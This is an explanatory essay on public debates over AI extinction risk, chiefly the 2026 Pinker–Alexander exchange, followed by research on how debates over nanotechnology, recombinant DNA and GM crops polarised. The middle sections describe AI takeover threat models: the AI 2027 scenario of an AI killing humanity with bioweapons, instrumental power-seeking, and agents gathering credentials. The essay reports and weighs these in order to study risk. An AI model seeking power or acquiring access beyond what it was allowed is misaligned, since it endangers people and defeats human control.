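The survey from the Harvard event in March 2026 is a better source than a million views, which can't show whether anyone learned anything or changed their mind. As noted earlier, the audience was self-selected. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13.

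*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range of probabilities as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because the survey offered only seven ranges and the median moved up by one.

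People who had known little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be due to chance. We would expect the rest of the pattern if the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others. It also fits the 2023 collaboration, where people who had already heard the case for concern hardly changed their views.

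Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares describe this as consistent with newcomers feeling surer about a subject they had been unsure of. It could also be a warning sign, because the newcomers had heard about an hour of discussion with one invited speaker, on a question that divides experts who have studied it for years. They might reasonably have left less sure than they arrived.

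The results call for caution because Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, although the study reports its main limits openly. Nobody who held the sceptical view argued for it. People who had just listened to a warning may also have felt that a higher answer was expected, even in an anonymous poll. A lecture by LeCun with the same kind of survey might well shift answers in the other direction, and the two results would not show which audience was better informed.

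Intelligence Squared, an American debate series, also polls its audience twice but lets people say they are undecided. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes the series' debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence", which began with 30% of the audience for the motion, 41% against and 29% undecided. With so many undecided, a side could gain many votes without converting any opponents. But some people do change sides, as Vice's reporter did after arriving opposed to the motion.

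Justine Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that winners of Intelligence Squared debates tended to use the discussion to take up their opponents' points, while losers kept promoting their own. This is mildly encouraging, because an audience learns more when speakers answer each other. But a speaker can take up a point and answer it badly, and a side with a strong case may find its opponents' points easier to answer.

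Staging a debate can also mislead people about how experts are divided. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Compared with participants who saw only the numbers, they thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at telling which issues had a strong consensus.

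AI researchers are divided about existential risk, so having two speakers on each side is not false balance in the usual sense. But the choice of guests distorts the picture, because someone who thinks the risk is 5% and is unsure about it makes a less exciting guest. Nobody in Bartlett's debate started with an estimate between 1% and 10%, although many of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave one in that range.

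Viewers also respond to things unrelated to AI. In spring 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in a $10,000 debate against an anonymous AI director. Shapira (2026) reviews the response in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*, with one segment on why Yudkowsky wore steampunk clothes and another on YouTube comments such as "Five minutes in, already unhinged".

### Why debate anyway?

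Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast on which he argues that AI will probably drive humanity extinct. In June 2026 he debated members of a conference audience in Berkeley. He defended the claims that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will manage to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if somebody did. Challengers came up one at a time, and a new one took over whenever half the audience raised their flags.

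The transcript in Shapira (2026) shows how live argument can reveal that people have misunderstood what they disagree about. The first challenger argued that training a "godlike" AI might need more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira answered that AI would become more power-efficient. The challenger asked how soon, then said he didn't expect such a system before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon. They had spent several minutes arguing about power supplies without establishing that they disagreed about the claim, a misunderstanding that could have lasted for months in an exchange of essays. A later challenger began by asking what "soon" and "godlike" meant, and learned that Shapira would call even 2050 "pretty soon".

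Another challenger asked how Shapira judges whether his debates succeed, and suggested that warnings might steer researchers towards safety and so lower the risk. Shapira said he saw no sign of this and called humanity "generally insane". The flags then went up, ending the exchange before he had named any measure of success.

Debates can be worth holding even if they don't reduce the risk from AI. Many people will hear about that risk from posts like Coxon's, which present one side, and few will read a technical paper. Even a flawed debate lets them see that informed people disagree and hear an objection from someone who believes it.

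Debates also put claims on record. At the Munk Debate, LeCun predicted that language models would soon become obsolete. More than three years later, they are still the basis of the leading AI systems, so his prediction looks poor so far, although "soon" is imprecise. Anyone can now hold McAfee to his threshold in the same way.

Hosts can also try to make sure that the two sides understand each other. The contents list for Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* includes a segment on Shapira passing the "ideological Turing test", which means describing an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts it as their own. The guest, Steven Balik, had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". The list also includes a 75-second segment on common ground between Shapira and Balik.

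A debate needs opponents who are willing to appear. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* has a segment on the psychologist Steven Pinker called "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" Turning down an invitation would be weak evidence that someone's arguments are bad, because quick and confident speakers have an advantage on stage, and a person who wants time to check a source before answering may do better in writing.

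## What did the 2026 letters between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander settle?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker answered with an open letter, Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker responded with a long essay on 23 November.

Pinker and Alexander agree that staged debates are a poor way to find the truth, and Pinker admits that language models became more capable than he expected. They still disagree about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

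### A challenge to a duel

On 20 September, Alexander offered on X to debate Pinker. He wrote that Pinker had done enough calling "us" paranoid and preposterous, and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. The offer included an audience vote, with money at stake. Alexander had never debated in public before.

Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which the magazine Quillette published six days later. He called such debates a spectator sport that turns a complex issue into a choice between two sides and rewards put-downs. He had taken part in only one, which he and his partner won after an opponent opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. He also thought people should bet on checkable predictions, not on who persuades an audience. The Munk Debate supports this point, since a three-point swing in an email vote decided the winner.

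Alexander agreed that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking, and said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and joked that California's penal code left him no lawful way to challenge Pinker to a duel. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. This is candid, but it makes Pinker's refusal look sensible, because an event designed to embarrass one speaker would have taught the audience little about AI.

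### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker first argues that people worried about AI misunderstand intelligence, treating it as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull humans to clever humans to AI, and ends in a machine that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He is disputing the first claim in the case for concern, that AI will become more capable than people.

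Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake humans. He also gives evidence that different abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

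Alexander compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains almost nothing. Still, a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander's point is that a word that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones.

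This is a good answer to the objection that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. But the 80% figure describes how AI models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. Suppose three generations of a model score 30, 60 and 90 at exams and 5, 10 and 15 at running a café, on scales where a competent person scores 90 at both. A single factor explains all the differences between the models, because their two scores rise in proportion. Yet the third model matches a person only at exams, and at the same pace it would take another 15 generations to match a person at running a café.

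Alexander anticipates this objection. He accepts that AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others, but argues that if it keeps improving, it will eventually be better even at the things it does worst. That follows, but "eventually" could be a long time. These weaknesses also affect the risk, because an AI that can hack but can't keep a power station running still needs people.

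Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. A drug trial takes years however clever the scientist is, so there is good reason to doubt that any machine could quickly learn everything. But people face the same limit, so this doesn't show that AI can't surpass them. The case for concern also doesn't require a machine that knows everything.

Research on *g* had also come up in Pinker's earlier correspondence with Hanania, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Hanania suggested that arguments about *g* had primed people to place animals, humans and machines on one scale. Alexander thinks the evidence justifies doing so.

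### What Pinker predicted about language models

The two men had already argued about this in 2022. That June, Alexander and Gary Marcus publicly disputed how far language models would improve through scaling (making them larger and training them on more data). Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others discussed the same questions by email. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

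In one of the blunders, noticed by Marcus, GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed to count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. According to Alexander, Pinker had made the same mistake about GPT-2 in 2019 and made it again in 2023. That year Pinker pointed out that AI failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote that he doubted it would "improve exponentially".

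GPT-4 could do the sum, so Alexander was right about that. The 2023 remark is harder to judge because the answer depends on what we measure. A test score that stops at 100% can't grow exponentially for long, but the length of the tasks that AI can complete might.

Pinker has conceded the general point that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report based on an article in The Decoder. The report appeared on 29 September, a week before Alexander listed the failed predictions, so Pinker's change of mind came more from what the models did after 2022 than from Alexander's letter.

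His record is a reason to discount his sense of where AI's limits are. Alexander concludes that progress will level off one day, but that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a reason not to be sure the limit is near, but it doesn't make continued progress certain. If each new generation had a 10% chance of ending the trend by failing to improve on the last, the chance of three more improvements would be 73%, and of ten more, 35%.

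The 2022 dispute was also easier to settle, because both sides had a view about what the next models would do and the next model arrived within a year. No product release can show in the same way whether a far more capable system would kill people, so Alexander's being right about scaling is only limited evidence that he is right about extinction.

### Would a machine seek power?

Pinker's best-known objection to scenarios such as the paper-clip machine is that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. He disputes the inference that a capable machine would be dangerous.

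*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to both men in Rand's voice, summarises Alexander's view as the claim that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended. If that is his argument, it doesn't require the machine to want to dominate. Pinker's own November essay begins with an example, quoting the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans have become "too much of an impediment".

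The reply leaves open how often a machine with unintended goals would try to gain power. People worried about AI risk usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paper-clip machine. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea is too murky to have made meaningful predictions about the real world, and that philosophical predictions of this kind have a poor record. The criticism has some force. Instrumental convergence could explain why some agents collect credentials, but those agents could also have merely learned from their training how hackers behave. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to predict which systems will gather power and under what conditions.

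According to Robbins, Pinker also thinks that AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protects us, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines. They disagree here about whether people would correct a problem in time. Pinker is right about today's systems, which would stop working without human labour. In *AI 2027*, the AI no longer depends on people by the time it kills them. Dependence therefore protects us only as long as people keep doing the essential work. The letters would have been more useful if they had led to a forecast of how long that will be.

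### Is safety ordinary engineering?

According to IT之家, Pinker takes dangers from AI such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, but thinks talk of doom doesn't help with any of them. He recommends careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

This argument also holds that people will notice and correct problems. Engineers have made aeroplanes and bridges very safe, partly by studying each failure. This method works if the builders take care and society survives the failures they learn from.

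Pinker's second admission weakens the assumption that the people building AI are careful. IT之家 reports that he hadn't expected AI firms to release products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about the risks. This doesn't refute his position, because independent oversight is meant to deal with careless firms, but it means his optimism depends both on engineers doing the safety work and on somebody making their employers let them.

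Pinker and Alexander both want better safety research, but they disagree mainly about whether society would survive AI failures. Pinker's argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, depends on failures appearing while they are still small enough to fix, and Alexander has to give a reason to think they might not. Past success with aeroplanes can't settle this, because no air crash could have ended aviation, let alone humanity.

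### The odds, and an extinction scenario with a date

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) gives Alexander's probability of extinction by AI as between one in five and one in three, figures he takes from two blog posts. He remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

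The comparison with Rubio is unfair, because the nomination has a date and, as Pinker himself says, Alexander's estimate doesn't. Pinker's complaint about false precision is stronger, since an estimate that moves between 20% and 33% from one post to another is clearly rough. But a rough estimate is still informative, since Alexander would presumably reject both 1% and 90%.

It was fair of Pinker to open with *AI 2027*, because Alexander is one of its named authors and it is a more serious target than the paper-clip machine, which Pinker had singled out in September. But readers could mistake the date he gives for the predicted date of extinction. Just after giving the odds of extinction, he writes that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". That was their most likely year for superintelligence, and in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. He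 does add that their median dates were later.

A reader can also find this scenario absurd and still accept Alexander's estimate. Each added detail makes a story less likely, just as a feminist bank teller is less likely than a bank teller, so a vivid story shouldn't make anyone more confident. If extinction could happen in twenty ways, each with a 1% chance and no two able to happen together, the total risk would be 20%, even though any given one would almost certainly not happen. Mocking the drones that hunt down survivors is therefore little help in estimating the total.

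### Was either man dishonourable?

Each man complains about how the other argues, so we can check whether each quotes his opponent accurately, answers the strongest version of the argument, admits errors and avoids commenting on his opponent's motives.

Alexander quoted Pinker's argument about intelligence before answering it, which is good practice. His accusations on X were less precise. He wrote that Pinker had mainly said, or boosted other people saying, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Because he combined "said" and "boosted", readers can't tell which words were Pinker's own.

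Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that attacking an idea isn't attacking a person. This addresses only part of Alexander's complaint, which was about insults to "us". Pinker has been harsh about that group. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints his statement that people worried about existential risk from AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the effective altruism movement. He said the movement had "jumped the shark" when it turned from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

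This mocks how a group reasons, but it doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and it includes a real argument about long chains of doubtful assumptions. "Dishonourable" is too strong. Remarks about sex and lifestyle would be worse, since they invite people to ignore a speaker without hearing the argument. If Pinker shared such remarks approvingly, he broke his own rule.

Pinker argued against weak versions of the concern when he chose the paper-clip machine as his example and described superintelligence as perfect omniscience. Alexander was more careful, and raised several objections to his own view, including that *g* might be a quirk of humans or of biology. But he understated the importance of Pinker's distinction when he called it hair-splitting.

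Pinker conceded more than Alexander did. His two admissions concern the subject of the dispute and make his own case harder to argue. Alexander conceded that his challenge wasn't an attempt to find the truth, and that his theory linking animal neurons to the size of AI models is speculative. He also apologised for the many podcasters who had pestered Pinker after the challenge.

Pinker was more polite about motives, at least in September, when he called Alexander's integrity inspiring. He suggested that Alexander was defending his honour, which Alexander more or less confirmed by writing that he wanted to watch Pinker squirm on stage. Both seem to have become less polite later. Pinker titled the first part of his November essay "Really? Really?" and began it by using Alexander's own scenario against him. According to Robbins, Pinker also called concern about the suffering of machines "depraved",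 while Alexander compared sceptics on that subject to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

### Which policies do both accept?

Robbins complains that Pinker and Alexander agree on most of what matters, including that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. But Robbins also reports that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research proves inadequate, so the two agree less about a ban than the complaint suggests.

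Pinker and Alexander agree most clearly on safety research and regulation. Pinker's safeguards include making firms pay for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power and, according to IT之家, an international agreement to slow AI development. Their different estimates of extinction risk matter most for the worldwide slowdown, because someone who thinks extinction scenarios are preposterous has little reason to support one.

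Alexander is less radical than some of his allies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sharply disagrees with him, reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want worried firms and countries to stop even if their rivals carry on, and worried employees to resign. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that stopping alone would reduce the chances of making AI safe without a global pause. His view of what a single firm should do now may therefore be closer to Pinker's than to that of the people who want Anthropic to shut down.

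### What did writing add?

Pinker took seven weeks to write his November essay, which Quillette lists as a 52-minute read. Alexander could cite studies of rats and birds that a live audience could not have checked during a debate. Each man could quote the other's exact words, and readers can still compare the quotations with the originals. Their discussion of whether intelligence is one quantity went further than anything in the Munk Debate, where the speakers kept changing the subject.

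The exchange turned uncivil even though it was in writing, as Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley's 2003 argument about nanotechnology had. The written format also let the dispute grow, and Pinker's second piece was more than six times as long as his first. Robbins thinks the public will see a frightened man and a calm man and have little idea what they are arguing about. The exchange had no moderator to make Pinker and Alexander define "superintelligence" or put a date on the risk, and nobody surveyed readers to find out whether they understood the question better afterwards.

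On 27 November, Pinker continued the argument on the podcast of a friendlier host, Michael Shermer of *Skeptic* magazine. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, lists the topics as whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means, and where the estimates of extinction come from. The letters had covered much the same questions.

Pinker's suggestion in September that bets should be about verifiable predictions may be the most useful one in the exchange. He and Alexander could list the ten tasks at which the best current AI does worst compared with people, and bet on how many the next generation will improve at without special training. Alexander's view implies that nearly all the scores will rise together, and Pinker's that the gains will be patchy. The result wouldn't show whether AI will kill anyone, but they would have an answer within a year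 or two, as they did after 2022.

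## How do debates about new technologies become polarised?

A debate becomes polarised when large groups take opposing sides and the members of each group start to agree with one another on separate questions as well. The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander turned personal, but a personal quarrel between two writers doesn't necessarily divide other people.

Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, distinguishes two meanings of polarisation. Opinions can move further apart, or they can come to follow people's party or ideology, which is the meaning Rekker prefers. Members of a profession can disagree widely without being polarised in this second sense, as long as how they vote doesn't predict their opinions. Opinion on climate change is polarised in this sense in the United States, where 84% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans accept that human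 activity is causing it.

### How a position becomes a badge

Hardly anyone can check the evidence on a new technology, so people rely on somebody they trust. This usually works. In *What is the “science of science communication”?* (2015), Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who led much of the research on this, points out that half of Americans wrongly believe antibiotics kill viruses, but that this does them little harm because they know to see a doctor and take what she prescribes. People are best at judging who knows what among people like themselves, and every large group includes some who understand science, so groups that listen to different people still tend to reach the same answer.

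Debates about new technologies start to polarise when groups trust different people and those people disagree. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested how this affects opinions of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In an experiment with about 1,600 American adults, they attributed arguments about its risks and benefits to fictional policy experts. People tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took.

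Over time, a person's position on a technology can become a sign of which group they belong to. One person's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no effect on where the waste goes, but it may affect how friends and colleagues treat that person. In *Fixing the Communications Failures*, Kahan (2010) argues that people endorse whichever position strengthens their ties to others who share their commitments.

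New information then stops helping. Kahan's 2015 essay describes a study in which people read about a highly qualified scientist and said whether they considered him an expert. Half read that he thought a risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. People mostly accepted him as an expert if he agreed with their group. Each group can therefore sincerely believe that most scientists are on its side, so appealing to the scientific consensus won't settle the argument.

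The media can widen the division because conflict attracts attention. In a 2017 study, William Brady and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional word expressing moral emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets. The words may not have caused all of the increase, since people also write more emotionally about more gripping events. *Bridging the gap* describes a related hypothesis, that ideological gaps in belief widen as media coverage of an issue grows.

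Once a debate has two camps, firms, campaigners and parties can gain from keeping them apart. A party can use the issue to bring out its voters, and a campaign group to raise money. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, point out that cultural conflict makes it easier to mislead the public, whether to sell a harmful technology or to block a harmless one. Such campaigns also give people new cues about what their side believes, which polarises the debate further. This step is hard to test, because researchers can't randomly assign political parties to technologies.

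Most technologies never become polarised. Medical X-rays, artificial sweeteners and power lines all carry some suspected risk, but Americans don't divide over them along political lines. In a 2013 post for his Yale research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan warns against studying only the issues that polarised, because a supposed cause may have been just as present in those that didn't. People rely on those who share their values for nearly everything they know, so that habit alone can't explain why they fight about nuclear power and not about X-rays.

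### Facts, values and distrust

Two people who argue about a genetically modified crop may disagree about a question of fact, such as whether it harms insects. They may instead disagree about a question of values, such as whether a few companies should own the patents on seeds, and more evidence about insects won't help resolve that. Or one of them may distrust the institution that tested the crop, in which case another study by the same institution is unlikely to restore trust.

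Scheufele observes in *Science communication as political communication* that debates about science often blur the line between the science itself and its political, moral and legal implications. People may dispute a fact because they dislike the policy that seems to follow from it.

Rekker distinguishes disputes *based on* science from disputes *of* science. When economists disagree about whether governments should cut spending in a recession, both sides cite research and accept its authority. When a movement rejects a finding that nearly all specialists accept, it challenges that authority. More research could settle the first kind of dispute but may only provide more material for the second. The distinction is hardest to apply to new technologies, because there may not yet be a consensus to reject.

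Distrust can also be general or particular. The Cultural Cognition Project argues in a post that general distrust of science almost certainly doesn't cause the worst conflicts, since most Americans in every group think highly of scientists. The international survey led by Cologna (2025) did find lower trust in scientists among conservatives and among people who think common sense should outrank expertise. Both can be true, because a modest average difference in trust would affect all scientific issues about equally, yet only a few polarise.

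### The nanotechnology experiment

Cultural cognition is the tendency to judge evidence about a risk by the values of one's social group. According to the theory, people who admire commerce resist evidence that a product is dangerous, because accepting it would justify restrictions on business. People who blame commerce for inequality find the same evidence easy to believe.

Nanotechnology was a good subject for a test because most people had no opinion to defend. Kahan and four colleagues expected people to divide as they learned more about it. Some researchers had concluded that everyone would come to like it, because polls had found that the few Americans who knew about it did. Kahan's team published the experiment in Nature Nanotechnology as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues,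 2008), an earlier working paper, gives the details.

In December 2006, 1,862 American adults took an online survey about nanotechnology. About 1,500 of them read only a neutral description of the technology. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs, in random order. One listed benefits such as stronger materials, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other described the risks that some of the materials would be harmful to breathe in or would damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices would threaten privacy.

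Everyone then rated the risks against the benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favourable. Thirty statements measured their values on two dimensions. One runs from "hierarchical" people, who are comfortable with differences of rank, to "egalitarian" people, who are not. The other runs from "individualists", who want people left to look after themselves, to "communitarians", who put more weight on the needs of the group.

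| Group | Neutral description only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The two opposed groups held similar views when they were not given the information, but differed by 0.24 points when they were. The paragraphs had no apparent effect on the overall average.

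The experiment also suggested why people who know about nanotechnology tend to like it. Among those who had read only the neutral description, 81% of people already familiar with the technology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns and the internet, which knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. The team concluded that individualistic values probably lead some people both to read about new technology and to worry less about its dangers.

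However, the effect was small. A change of 0.16 is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step on the scale. If the 350 readers were split evenly among the four combinations of values, each group had fewer than 90 people. The team also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to get a significant result. Different people read the two versions, so the team did not observe any individual changing their mind.

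The prediction drawn from the study has not held up well. Kahan and Rejeski wrote in 2009 that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. A few years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle* reported that only 5% of Americans had heard a lot about it, down from 10% in 2006. People may have been ready to divide over nanotechnology, but no political party or large campaign gave them a reason to.

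### How well has the theory held up?

Critics object first that the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values, worldviews and political ideology, according to the research review *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*. If "culture" just means politics, the theory adds little to the observation that the left and the right disagree.

The theory also explains much less outside the United States. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested it on survey data from 44,378 people in 23 countries, mostly in Europe. Cultural values and political identity explained just under 4% of the variation in people's beliefs about climate change, and less than 1% of the variation in what they did about it. General surveys measure values roughly, which weakens any correlation, but better measurement would have to raise these figures enormously to match the American ones.

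Kahan's most striking claim has held up least well. He argued that people who are good at reasoning polarise *more*, because they use their skill to defend their group. The main evidence was a test with a table of numbers. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective if we don't work out the percentages. Kahan's team also presented the same numbers as the results of a gun-control law. People with good numerical skills did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but lost that advantage when it didn't.

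*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, and five political issues. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. The paper also lists ten earlier attempts by others to replicate the result, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

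Researchers don't fully agree on how to count these attempts. Stagnaro and colleagues count a European study, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), as a failure. Connor's team reported reproducing the effect but found no extra polarisation among numerate people. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed another of the failures.

Even so, the new study supports the more modest claim that identity affects reasoning. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and the difference was still 8 points after the researchers allowed for people's existing beliefs about the issue. That adjustment matters because, as we saw with Bayes' rule, two people with different starting beliefs can move further apart without any bias. But the effect didn't appear in *COVID-19 and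 Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which gave 1,114 Americans similar tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines and found that Democrats and Republicans read them equally well.

These later studies are mostly about climate change and party politics, and none repeats the nanotechnology experiment. Their results make it more plausible that values influence how people read balanced information, but also suggest that the influence is usually modest.

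### Drexler and Smalley: is it possible, and should we be afraid?

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules into place. He also warned that assemblers that could copy themselves might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

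Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that molecular assemblers could never work. He said an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction, and there would be no room for them. Atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of going where they should.

Drexler answered in open letters that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, which build proteins inside living cells, already assemble complex molecules without them. Smalley replied that this kind of biology needs water and can't make steel or a silicon chip, and asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind. These were good questions, and each man was forcing the other to be more specific.

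Chemical & Engineering News published the exchange in December 2003. In it, Smalley also described essays by schoolchildren who were worried about self-replicating robots, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

By then the argument had shifted from chemistry to fear. If assemblers are impossible, nobody needs to worry about grey goo and ordinary nanotechnology research is safe from a public backlash, but if they are possible, it is reckless to dismiss the danger. Each man therefore had a reason unrelated to chemistry to care about the answer, and readers could reasonably wonder whether it had influenced him.

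The two questions were easier to answer separately. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal Nanotechnology that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that copy themselves and roam free. That removes much of the reason for fear, but it doesn't settle whether assemblers can work. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments. The dispute was still unresolved, and the public had barely noticed it. In Kahan's survey, taken three years after the letters, more than 80% of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

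### Asilomar: early rules, a narrow agenda

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments until they had discussed the dangers.

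About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research but postpone the most dangerous experiments. They called for stricter precautions for experiments with a higher estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

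The scientists managed this partly because they acted early. They did not all agree, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions were needless. But few had a company or public reputation that depended on taking either side. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should settle such rules as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

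Critics object to who took part and what they were allowed to discuss. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium, and had in effect made public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that this approach let scientists define the problem as one they could solve.

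The public soon demanded a say anyway. When Harvard planned a secure laboratory for this research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings and halted the work for several months. It then asked a board of local residents to study the question. The board heard both sides and recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the city adopted its advice in 1977.

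The example of the Cambridge board suggests that non-specialists could have taken part at Asilomar without preventing the agreement. But it is only one case, from a city with many academics, and the board dealt with the same narrow question of laboratory safety. The questions that Asilomar left out, including who should own altered organisms and whether anyone should release them, came up again over genetically modified crops.

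### Genetically modified crops: when reassurance stops working

Europeans did not reject genetically modified food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began to sell a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well.

In March of the same year, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected and killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn, Europe began receiving shipments of soya from the United States that mixed genetically modified and ordinary beans. Shoppers couldn't tell which products contained modified soya, so they couldn't avoid it. The regulators who told them not to worry seemed very similar to those who had been wrong about beef.

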